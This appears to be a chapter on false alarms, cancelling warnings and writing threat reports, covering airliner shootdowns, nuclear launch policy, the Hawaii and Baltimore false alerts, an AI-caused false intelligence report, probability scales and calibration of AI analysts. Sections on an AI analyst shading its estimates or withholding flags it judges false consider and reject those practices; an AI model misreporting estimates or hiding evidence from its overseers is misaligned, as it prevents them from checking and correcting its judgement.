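Two earlier shootdowns of airliners also happened when the people firing expected an attack. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported an Iranian fighter descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing. The Navy's investigators suggested that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, so its failure to answer them was very weak evidence that it was hostile.

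On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American forces in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. Iranian investigators said the missile unit had failed to realign its equipment after moving, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. They also said the operator couldn't reach his commanders and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered the Iranian account incomplete.

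Expecting an attack was reasonable in all three cases. Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times in just over a year. That expectation belongs in the base rate, but if it also affects whether a sailor reads an aircraft as climbing or descending, the crew counts it twice. As a precaution, someone who hasn't heard what the others suspect can read out the height and speed. Governments can also clear most innocent aircraft from the area before an expected attack. Closing the airspace around Tehran that morning would have disrupted travel for a few hours, and Iran could have reopened it at any time.

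### A delayed order for nuclear retaliation

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the timetable for "launch under attack", a policy that preserves the option of firing American missiles before an incoming strike arrives. The land-based missiles must launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and deciding. The president might have to decide before anyone could be certain that the attack was real.

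Falcone and colleagues want to replace this policy with "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to retaliate later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces could still carry out the order. The president could also ready the submarines and land-based missiles while keeping the bombers on the ground, to make a false alarm less likely to cause escalation.

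Falcone and colleagues address the objection that the country might lose its missiles or its president while it waits. They say hundreds of missiles would probably survive in their silos, according to simulations by researchers at MIT. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty and not worth hitting. They add that the delayed order would remain in force if the president died.

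The reply about missiles is fairly strong for the United States, although it relies on simulations of a war that nobody has fought. It does not help a country with a small force that a first strike could mostly destroy. The reply about command creates a new danger, because the forces will fire after a false alarm unless the cancellation reaches them. Suppose the order goes to ten units, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation. The chance that at least one misses it is about 1%, which is far too high when the result could be a nuclear war.

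Falcone and colleagues consider a similar danger, in which an attacker fakes a warning in several systems at once and cuts communications after the president has given the order. They answer that the delay gives people time to find another channel, and that other channels should still work because there has been no real attack. An even safer rule would forbid a unit that has lost contact from firing unless it has its own evidence of nuclear explosions on American territory. If a message were lost after a false alarm, the unit would then not fire. But a unit without a reliable way to detect explosions might fail to retaliate after a real attack. Falcone and colleagues mention confirmation of impact as evidence worth waiting for, but don't say whether an isolated unit would need it.

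### Cancelling a missile warning

People may already be acting on a warning when it turns out to be false, so withdrawing it needs its own procedure. The American instruction SI 534-16 sets one out for theatre missile warning. In the passages Hayes quotes, a unit that has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation message over the data network and announce the cancellation in a voice conference. If a technical fault keeps producing false reports, the unit must, when necessary, shut down its own links until somebody corrects the problem.

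A cancellation also has to make clear what it cancels. When a unit reports one real missile twice, under two track numbers, the instruction requires the unit to cancel one report and confirm by voice that the missile is real. Without that confirmation, some people might leave their shelters while the missile is still on its way.

Confirming that everyone has heard is harder. During a conference, the unit calls on participants one by one, says "Nothing Heard" if somebody doesn't answer, and moves on. It normally tries to reach the missing participants on another line. According to the instruction, some users won't respond during real events, when they may have more urgent things to do. This is tolerable for a warning that has also gone out as data, but a commander who misses a cancellation may keep preparing a response that is no longer needed.

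The instruction also tries to keep false reports from going out by requiring two separate actions to release a warning in peacetime. Hayes points out that this is not a two-person rule. One operator can take both actions, and will do so if they wrongly believe that a missile is coming.

### Hawaii, 2018

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unscheduled missile drill during a shift change. His telephone message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but he also said, "This is not a drill." One employee believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert, clicked through a confirmation screen, and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. He could do this without anyone else's agreement, even though five other workers had recognised the drill.

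| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:08 a.m. | Phones, television and radio tell people to take shelter |
| 8:10 | The head of the state's National Guard confirms with US Pacific Command that there has been no launch |
| 8:13 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | Officials begin posting corrections on social media |
| 8:45 | Phones receive a second message, saying that the alarm was false |

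Officials knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took another 36 to tell everyone who had received it. The cancellation at 8:13 stopped the alert from reaching more phones, such as those that had been switched off, but didn't notify people who had already read the warning. The agency had no automated way to send a correction, and officials sought permission from the federal emergency agency before sending one manually. The governor later said he was slow to post on Twitter partly because he didn't know his login details.

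People would have had about 12 to 15 minutes' warning of a missile from North Korea, so the correction came more than 20 minutes after a real one would have landed. In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had believed the alert at first, and another 45% said they had been unsure. Some people drove frantically to reach their families. An agency could avoid most of the delay by writing the correction in advance, getting permission to use it, and putting it next to the button that sends the alert.

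### Baltimore County, 2025

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers recognised a false alarm just as quickly, but armed police still came. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline.

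| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

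Officers then drew their guns on Allen. The alert had become a false report of an armed person, even though the reviewers had dismissed it 11 minutes before the principal passed it on.

The cancellation reached the principal's phone, but the principal didn't notice it in time. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

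It is less clear what the police knew. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the county police, and somebody in the department knew that it was false, because the police facilitator had helped to cancel it. The department still sent officers, but neither the school system's timeline nor the inspector general's findings, as the Banner reports them, establish whether the school's police officer or the precinct had seen the cancellation before officers set out.

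The school system says that only its central safety staff can validate or cancel an alert, and other staff receive alerts to keep them informed. The principal should have contacted the safety office directly. But a principal who sees an apparent gun and can't reach that office may reasonably feel that somebody has to call the police. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that the school system review how many people receive alerts and hold training twice a year. The software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, so sending every unreviewed alert to the principal gives her many chances to make this mistake.

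A better design would put the word "cancelled" across the original image, so that anyone who opened the alert would see it. The police dispatcher could also check the alert's current status with the safety office while a car was on its way, so the check needn't delay sending it.

Four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials in November 2026. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four, and that gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation allowed the armed response to continue. The plaintiffs want a court order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

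### How sure to be before cancelling

Cancelling quickly also carries a risk, because withdrawing a true warning turns it into a miss. An enemy might send a false cancellation to make people abandon their precautions. The evidence needed to cancel should therefore depend on which precautions people will stop and how easily they could resume them. Bomber crews told to shut down their engines can easily restart them if the warning turns out to be true, but city residents told to leave their shelters may not be able to return as easily.

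When officials doubt a warning but can't prove it false, they can send an interim message saying that the warning is in question, that nobody should escalate, and that people in shelters should stay there. They can send this message on weaker evidence than a full cancellation would require because it leaves protective measures in place. It wouldn't have been necessary in Hawaii after 8:10 or at Kenwood after 7:06, because the people responsible had already determined that the alarm was false. They needed a cancellation that reached everyone who had received the alert, and a way to tell who hadn't yet read it.

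## Writing the report of an uncertain threat

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, described the episode, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

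Schuler (2026) summarizes CNN's account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard-format intelligence report, which circulated within the military. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst hadn't noticed the error, and commanders treated the report as accurate.

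Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's reporting on how far the operation went. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and another source said military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship sailed on.

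| What happened | Safeguard that should have caught the error |
|---|---|
| The chatbot drew a conclusion from mixed sources | Keep what a source reported apart from what the AI inferred |
| The analyst accepted the conclusion | Compare it with the manifest and the intercepts |
| AI put the findings into the standard format | Mark which parts came from AI |
| The report circulated | Have a second person check the evidence before release |
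| Commanders prepared to board | Require independent confirmation before a forceful step |
| Officials examined the evidence | This check worked, but aircraft were already flying |

Part of the right-hand column is inference. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they investigated, so the report probably carried no clear label. The published accounts don't mention a review before release, so there may have been no reviewer, or a reviewer may have missed the error. They also don't include the chatbot's answer, which may have contained a warning that the analyst left out. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN's own text credits the officials.

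One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond either. The claim about war is one person's judgement, but boarding the ship would at least have risked a serious quarrel with China.

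The sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before. Parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and they have no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A Pentagon strategy published in January aims to give three million personnel access to leading AI models. Yet the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

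After CNN's story, three Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can ensure that, just as none has rid intelligence of human errors. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. Supervisors can correct only the errors they notice, so a more realistic aim is to write reports in which a busy reader can find the errors.

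### What the report must contain

A person who may act on a threat report needs to find eight things in it:

- the claim, stated narrowly enough to turn out true or false
- the probability that the claim is true
- how confident the analyst is in that probability
- the evidence, with the origin and date of each item
- which parts an AI inferred
- the best innocent explanation
- what further evidence would settle the matter
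- when that evidence could arrive, and when it would be too late

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), already covers most of this for American analysts. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. They should also assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event could have a large impact, as is normal in threat flagging. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should similarly separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. The published accounts of the ship report don't make clear whether anyone checked it against Directive 203.

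The wording of the claim matters because a vague claim can be impossible to disprove. "The ship has links to nuclear proliferation" might mean only that its owner once did business with a suspect. A more specific claim, such as "At least one crate aboard holds parts for a nuclear weapons programme", is one that a customs officer can test by opening the crates.

A shortened report must keep its evidence attached. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements*, a companion directive, requires sourcing information in every version of a covered product that agencies send out, with limited exceptions. The report must also identify the original source of each item. Otherwise a reader may count two agencies' accounts of the same intercept as two pieces of evidence, which is how the chemist's file misled the second country in the border example.

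Several agencies have begun to label AI's contribution. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* describes an ODNI standard, issued in December 2024, that covers how analysts cite AI-assisted services and generative AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, uses a special template for products made without human involvement, according to ExecutiveGov. An intelligence bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2026 has a section on clearly labelling AI outputs used in targeting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, goes further and calls for explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support planning for nuclear options, because leaders may not realize that AI has shaped their picture of events.

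Marking the source of individual statements is more useful than labeling the whole document, which won't always be enough. The geospatial agency's template wouldn't have fitted the ship report, because a person had handled the report between the two uses of AI. And if analysts use AI for nearly everything, they will label nearly everything, and readers will stop noticing the labels. Readers should be able to tell that "The manifest lists 24 pumps" comes from a document, while "The pumps are for enriching uranium" may come only from the AI.

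Two British intelligence bodies commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The study found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when it was corroborated by other sources, which they could interpret without AI. That is sensible as long as the corroboration comes from outside the AI. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly drew on both public information and intercepts, so a reader could easily have thought that two kinds of source agreed about the cargo, when only the chatbot had connected them.

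### Why probability and confidence differ

Probability is how likely the claim is to be true, while confidence is how well supported that probability is, and therefore how much it might change with new evidence.

Suppose two reports each give a 20% chance that a crate holds weapons parts. The first relies on years of inspections, in which one in five similar crates from the same supplier held such parts. The second relies on one word in an intercepted phone call, and the machine translation of that word has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the translation is right, the probability that the crate holds weapons parts is 60%, and if it is wrong, the probability is close to zero.

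A commander who has to decide immediately should treat the two reports alike, because the cost formula uses only the probability. If she has an hour, she should have a linguist listen to the call in the second case. In the first case, another hour with the records probably won't help, and somebody will have to open the crate.

Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), break confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people would disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. The third is the most useful to someone deciding whether to wait. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they examined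 it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

American agencies had more trouble. A 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but never defined the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. The current directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. One reader could take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean a 70% chance of attack, and another could take it to mean 40%.

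Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may not stop readers from confusing them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), Daniel Irwin and David Mandel ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. The confidence terms shifted participants' estimates more than they widened the ranges around them, although lower confidence should have widened the range and left the estimate unchanged. The analysts confused likelihood and confidence as the other participants did. It is safer to give the range in numbers and name the evidence that would change it.

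### From "serious possibility" to standard scales

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate said that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack.

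Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. Many of his colleagues disliked it. He called them "poets" and those who wanted odds "mathematicians". Others kept returning to the idea. In January 1976, for example, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main series of reports.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq did much greater damage. It said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It also criticised what it called layering, in which analysts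 based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the earlier uncertainty. The ship report may have lost its uncertainty in a similar way when a chatbot's guess went into the standard format.

Much of the 2002 estimate was clear but wrong, so vague wording wasn't its main problem. A percentage wouldn't have made a weak source more reliable, but a stated probability and an account of its basis would have given readers more to question. According to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), the failure led Congress to write analytic standards into a 2004 law, which Directive 203 carries out. In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and an updated version is now in general use.

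| US Directive 203 | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
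| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The scales mostly agree, but "realistic possibility" can be misunderstood in the same way as Kent's phrase. Someone who hasn't seen the yardstick could easily take it to mean 10%.

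Both scales are also coarse at the extremes, where threat flagging most needs detail. In the earlier examples, the threshold for warning commanders was 0.2% and the threshold for stopping a traveller was 2%. The British term "remote chance" covers both, and the American scale doesn't go below 1%. At the other end, "almost certain" doesn't distinguish a 96% chance from the 99.9% that might be needed before firing.

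### Words against numbers

Readers may interpret the words differently from the writers even with the scale in front of them. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021). Some saw probabilities from a standard scale as words, some as numbers, and some as both. People's interpretations matched the scale more closely on three measures when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Adding words to the numbers gave no further benefit.

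Better words can help a little. In a 2015 paper, Emily Ho, David Budescu, Mandeep Dhami and Mandel built a scale from the numerical meanings that Canadian analysts gave to common terms, then tested it on British analysts. It matched the British analysts' understanding better than existing official scales did. Dhami and Mandel still favored numbers in *Words or Numbers?* (2021), a review of the research. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers handle them badly, but think training can fix much of this, while words will remain ambiguous.

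The British government uses words mainly because it thinks numbers would make judgements look "overly precise" when most judgements aren't based on quantitative data. This worry is fair, because a 37% chance of an attack seems to be a measurement, but the analyst may have no good reason to prefer 37% to 30%.

The analyst can write "about 35%, plausibly 20% to 50%", which is more honest about the uncertainty than "unlikely". Rounding an estimate to a category such as "unlikely" also loses information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding them to the seven categories of a standard scale made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Their finer distinctions evidently carried information, even though much of their work was judgement.

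Another worry is that officials will treat a number as more certain than it is and act rashly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of risky operations, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the operations and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the poorer estimators.

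The evidence favours giving readers numerical probabilities, with some caution about the people or machines that produce them. This evidence is weakest for very rare threats. Tournament questions often concern events with a reasonable chance of happening, and forecasting them well doesn't show that anybody can tell a 0.1% chance of an attack from a 1% chance. An analyst who can judge only the order of magnitude should write "closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100". An AI analyst can easily produce a figure to two decimal places, but readers should ignore the decimals until somebody has tested the AI's calibration.

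### Should the AI analyst shade its estimate for safety?

If designers make an AI analyst overstate the chance of an attack because a missed attack would be a disaster, they count the same harm twice, since the threshold for responding already accounts for it. Suppose the analyst puts the chance at 3% but is made to report 10%. In the bomber example the threshold was 9%, so the bombers would take off.

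The exaggeration compounds if it happens at several stages. If the AI analyst, a reviewer and a staff officer each double the odds to be on the safe side, a 3% probability becomes about 20%, and each may believe their own adjustment was modest.

It isn't clear whether adjusting the reported probability up or down is safer, because one report may reach both a customs officer who can open a crate and a naval commander who can board a ship. A 3% chance of a threat might be enough to justify opening the crate but too low to justify boarding the ship, so no single adjusted figure would suit both readers.

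The argument for shading a figure is better when readers predictably misread it. The national security officials in Friedman's larger study were prone to false positives, so a commander may react to 3% as if it were 15%. Reporting 1% might then lead to a wiser decision, and some people would think that matters more than an honest number when a war could follow.

Shading the estimate works only until readers find out. They will then correct for the shading without knowing how large it is, so one reader may take a later report of 60% to mean 90% and another may take it to mean 30%. The operator also can't check the system by comparing past reports with outcomes if some of those reports didn't give its real estimates. If a reader overreacts to 3%, the report can explain the figure better, for example by saying that about 97 of every 100 warnings with this estimate should turn out false and that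 3% is below the command's threshold for boarding.

Directive 203 supports reporting the plain estimate. It forbids analysts to distort an assessment for a particular audience or policy, and says they shouldn't avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. That also rules out moving an estimate towards 50% for safety. Correcting a known error is different because it makes estimates more accurate. For example, an AI analyst might lower its 10% estimates to 3% if they have come true only 3% of the time.

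An AI analyst can discuss the consequences of a decision, which a tired commander may forget. For example, it might note that a ship's home government would see a boarding within minutes. It should keep this discussion separate from its estimate of the threat, so that readers can accept the estimate without accepting the advice.

### May it withhold a flag it thinks is false?

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who was right not to pass on an alarm as genuine. In 1983, he judged a Soviet satellite warning to be false. An AI analyst might have equally good reasons to think a flag is false, and sending it could frighten people who have only minutes to decide. If the rules require an alert after any report of a missile launch, even a carefully worded report might do harm.

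Withholding reports also saves readers' attention. An AI analyst that reads a million messages a day has to leave out nearly all of them. Any analyst who chooses what to send is already applying a threshold, even if nobody has written it down. If reading a report does 1 unit of harm and missing a threat does 1,000, a report is worth sending only if the probability of a threat is above about 0.1%.

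The objection to letting the AI analyst move the reporting threshold case by case is that it may see only part of the evidence. Suppose the base rate of a threat is 1 in 10,000, and two AI analysts at different agencies each hold a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. Each puts the probability at about 1%, thinks the flag is false and doesn't report it. If the two pieces are independent, together they raise the probability to about 50%, but nobody finds this out because neither piece was reported.

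Wrongly withheld flags are also hard to discover, like other misses. If a system withholds 10,000 flags a month, with an average 0.2% chance of being real, about 20 of them are real threats. An adversary who learns what sort of evidence the system dismisses can make an attack resemble it. Petrov made one decision on one night, but copies of the same AI analyst could repeat a bad judgement at every site that uses it.

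Petrov told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false, and they could have disagreed. An AI analyst should likewise pass on any flag above the sending threshold, say that it is probably false, and give the reason. The operator should set that threshold in advance and have the system log everything below it, so that a person can read a random sample. If 0.2% of the logged flags are real, a sample of 500 would contain one real threat on average, so the sample is more likely to expose bad reasoning than to catch an attack. Other agencies' systems should also be able to search the log for matching evidence.

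Under this rule, an AI analyst will sooner or later pass on a flag that it has rightly called false, and somebody will overreact. Where that could be catastrophic, the operator should change how people respond to reports, so that a warning marked "probably false" leads to a phone call instead of an alert. If the analyst is allowed to hide evidence whenever it expects people to act foolishly, they can't correct it when its own judgement is wrong.

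### A ship report written badly and well

Suppose an AI analyst prepares a report on the *Corvina*, an invented cargo ship, on the morning of 5 May. A bad version might read:

> *Corvina* is carrying nuclear weapons components. Multiple intelligence sources indicate with high confidence that it is likely transporting components for a nuclear weapons programme. It docks on 9 May, leaving limited time for interdiction.

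The heading leaves out "likely". The "multiple sources" are a photograph and a phone call, and neither mentions nuclear weapons. "High confidence" and "likely" appear in the same sentence, and nothing explains either of them. The last sentence pushes the reader towards boarding the ship without quite recommending it. A better version of the same report might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one crate on the *Corvina* holds vacuum pumps meant for a nuclear weapons programme. |
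| Probability | About 4%, plausibly 1% to 10%. About 1 in 500 shipments of such pumps to this region is for a weapons programme, and the evidence below raises the odds roughly twentyfold. |
| Confidence | Low. The estimate depends mainly on a model number that nobody has fully read. |
| Evidence | A port agent's photograph of the manifest, taken on 2 May, shows 24 vacuum pumps. Two digits of the model number are illegible. In a call intercepted on 3 May, a shipping clerk says that nobody may open the crates. The translation is by machine. |
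| Inferred by AI | The AI analyst guessed the missing digits from similar orders. No source says that the pumps are the restricted model. |
| Innocent explanation | A fruit-drying factory near the port bought pumps from the same maker last year, and may want the crates sealed to keep the machinery clean. |
| What would settle it | The maker can confirm the model by 18:00 today. If it is restricted, the probability rises to about 30%. If not, it falls to about 0.2%. Customs officers can open the crates once the ship docks. |
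| Deadline | 9 May, when the ship docks. Unloading will take at least six hours. |
| Human checks | The duty analyst compared the photograph with this report at 10:15. No linguist has checked the call. |

The second version is longer, but a commander can get what she needs from it in a minute. If her threshold for boarding is 50%, even the worst answer from the maker wouldn't justify boarding, so she has no reason to launch aircraft while she waits. She can ask customs to meet the ship, which is well worth doing at 4%. If the report had used the American scale's term for 4%, "almost no chance", she might not have asked them.

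## Testing the system's confidence and its error record

The report on the *Corvina* put the chance of weapons parts at 4%. Opening the crates wouldn't show whether 4% was a good estimate, because a 4% claim can turn out true or false. An operator can test an AI analyst's confidence only by checking many claims. If the analyst is well calibrated, about 4 in every 100 of its 4% claims come true.

### Comparing claims with outcomes

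To test the system's confidence, the operator collects past estimates with known outcomes, groups them by stated probability, and calculates how often the predicted event occurred in each group. Suppose an AI analyst has assessed 1,000 suspicious cargoes, and customs officers later opened every one.

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 45 | 9% |
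| 50% | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| 90% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The analyst is about right at 10%, a little high at 50%, and badly overconfident at 90%. Bad luck can't explain the error at 90%, because with 200 claims the true rate is very probably between 53% and 67%. With only 20 claims, 12 of them true, the range would be about 36% to 81%.

The Brier score summarizes the whole record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% claim scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. The 90% group averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have got by saying 50% every time. The score for all 1,000 claims is 0.182.

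Researchers also use the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 8 percentage points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its average accuracy has zero calibration error, even though it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence score. In this example, an analyst that said 30% about every cargo would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which ship to search. The Brier score does penalise such an analyst, giving it 0.21.

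When threats are rare, even the Brier score barely measures misses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cargoes are dangerous. A system that assigns every cargo a 0% chance of being dangerous scores 0.00100. Another assigns 10% to 1,000 cargoes, 90 of which are dangerous, and 0% to the rest. It scores only slightly better, at 0.00092, even though it found 90 of the 100 threats. An operator should therefore report the share of threats caught alongside the score.

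### Correcting overconfidence

The simplest correction is to replace each stated probability with the observed rate, so that 90% becomes 60% and 50% becomes 45%. This lowers the Brier score on these 1,000 cargoes from 0.182 to 0.163. The operator should check the correction on new cases, because it will always look good on the cases used to derive it.

The correction fails when the base rate changes. In the example, 30% of the cargoes were dangerous, because analysts had sent only suspicious ones for assessment. Suppose the operator then connects the system to every ship that enters port, where 1 cargo in 1,000 is dangerous. A 90% claim has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, since the analyst made such claims for about 40% of the dangerous cargoes and 11% of the harmless ones. At the new base rate, a 90% claim is correct about 0.35% of the time, so the corrected figure of 60% is more than 150 times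 too high.

The operator can avoid this by keeping the likelihood ratio and applying it to the new base rate. But that works only if dangerous and harmless cargoes still look as they did in the test. If smugglers change their packaging, the likelihood ratio changes too, and the operator won't know until new outcomes come in.

### How well language models know what they know

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

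| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each stated at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guesses labelled as guesses. Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were nearly all close to 25% or above 80%, and it was often wrong when it gave a high probability. It was one of Google's newest models at the time, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

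The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7%, yet their Brier scores were almost equal. Because a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, the volunteer evidently had a better sense of which answers were guesses. This is only weak evidence about people in general, since it comes from one person and 200 questions.

The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a system reports. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models that are simply asked for a percentage give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompt design substantially changed calibration. A test therefore applies only to the prompt used, and rewording that prompt is a reason to test again.

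Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This can give better estimates than asking for a percentage, but it requires extra runs. Agreement also measures only consistency, so if a model misreads an intercepted word the same way each time, its answers will agree perfectly and still be wrong. Different models often share mistakes too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state this kind of confidence in a single answer. The planned experiment failed, and a fix devised afterwards worked, so the fix still needs a separate test.

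Letting a model decline to answer can make it look better than it is. Some OpenAI and Google models refused many of the questions about books, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal at 25%, the expected score for a random guess, because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions. An operator should likewise count the flags an AI analyst declines to assess. More reasoning may not help, since AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

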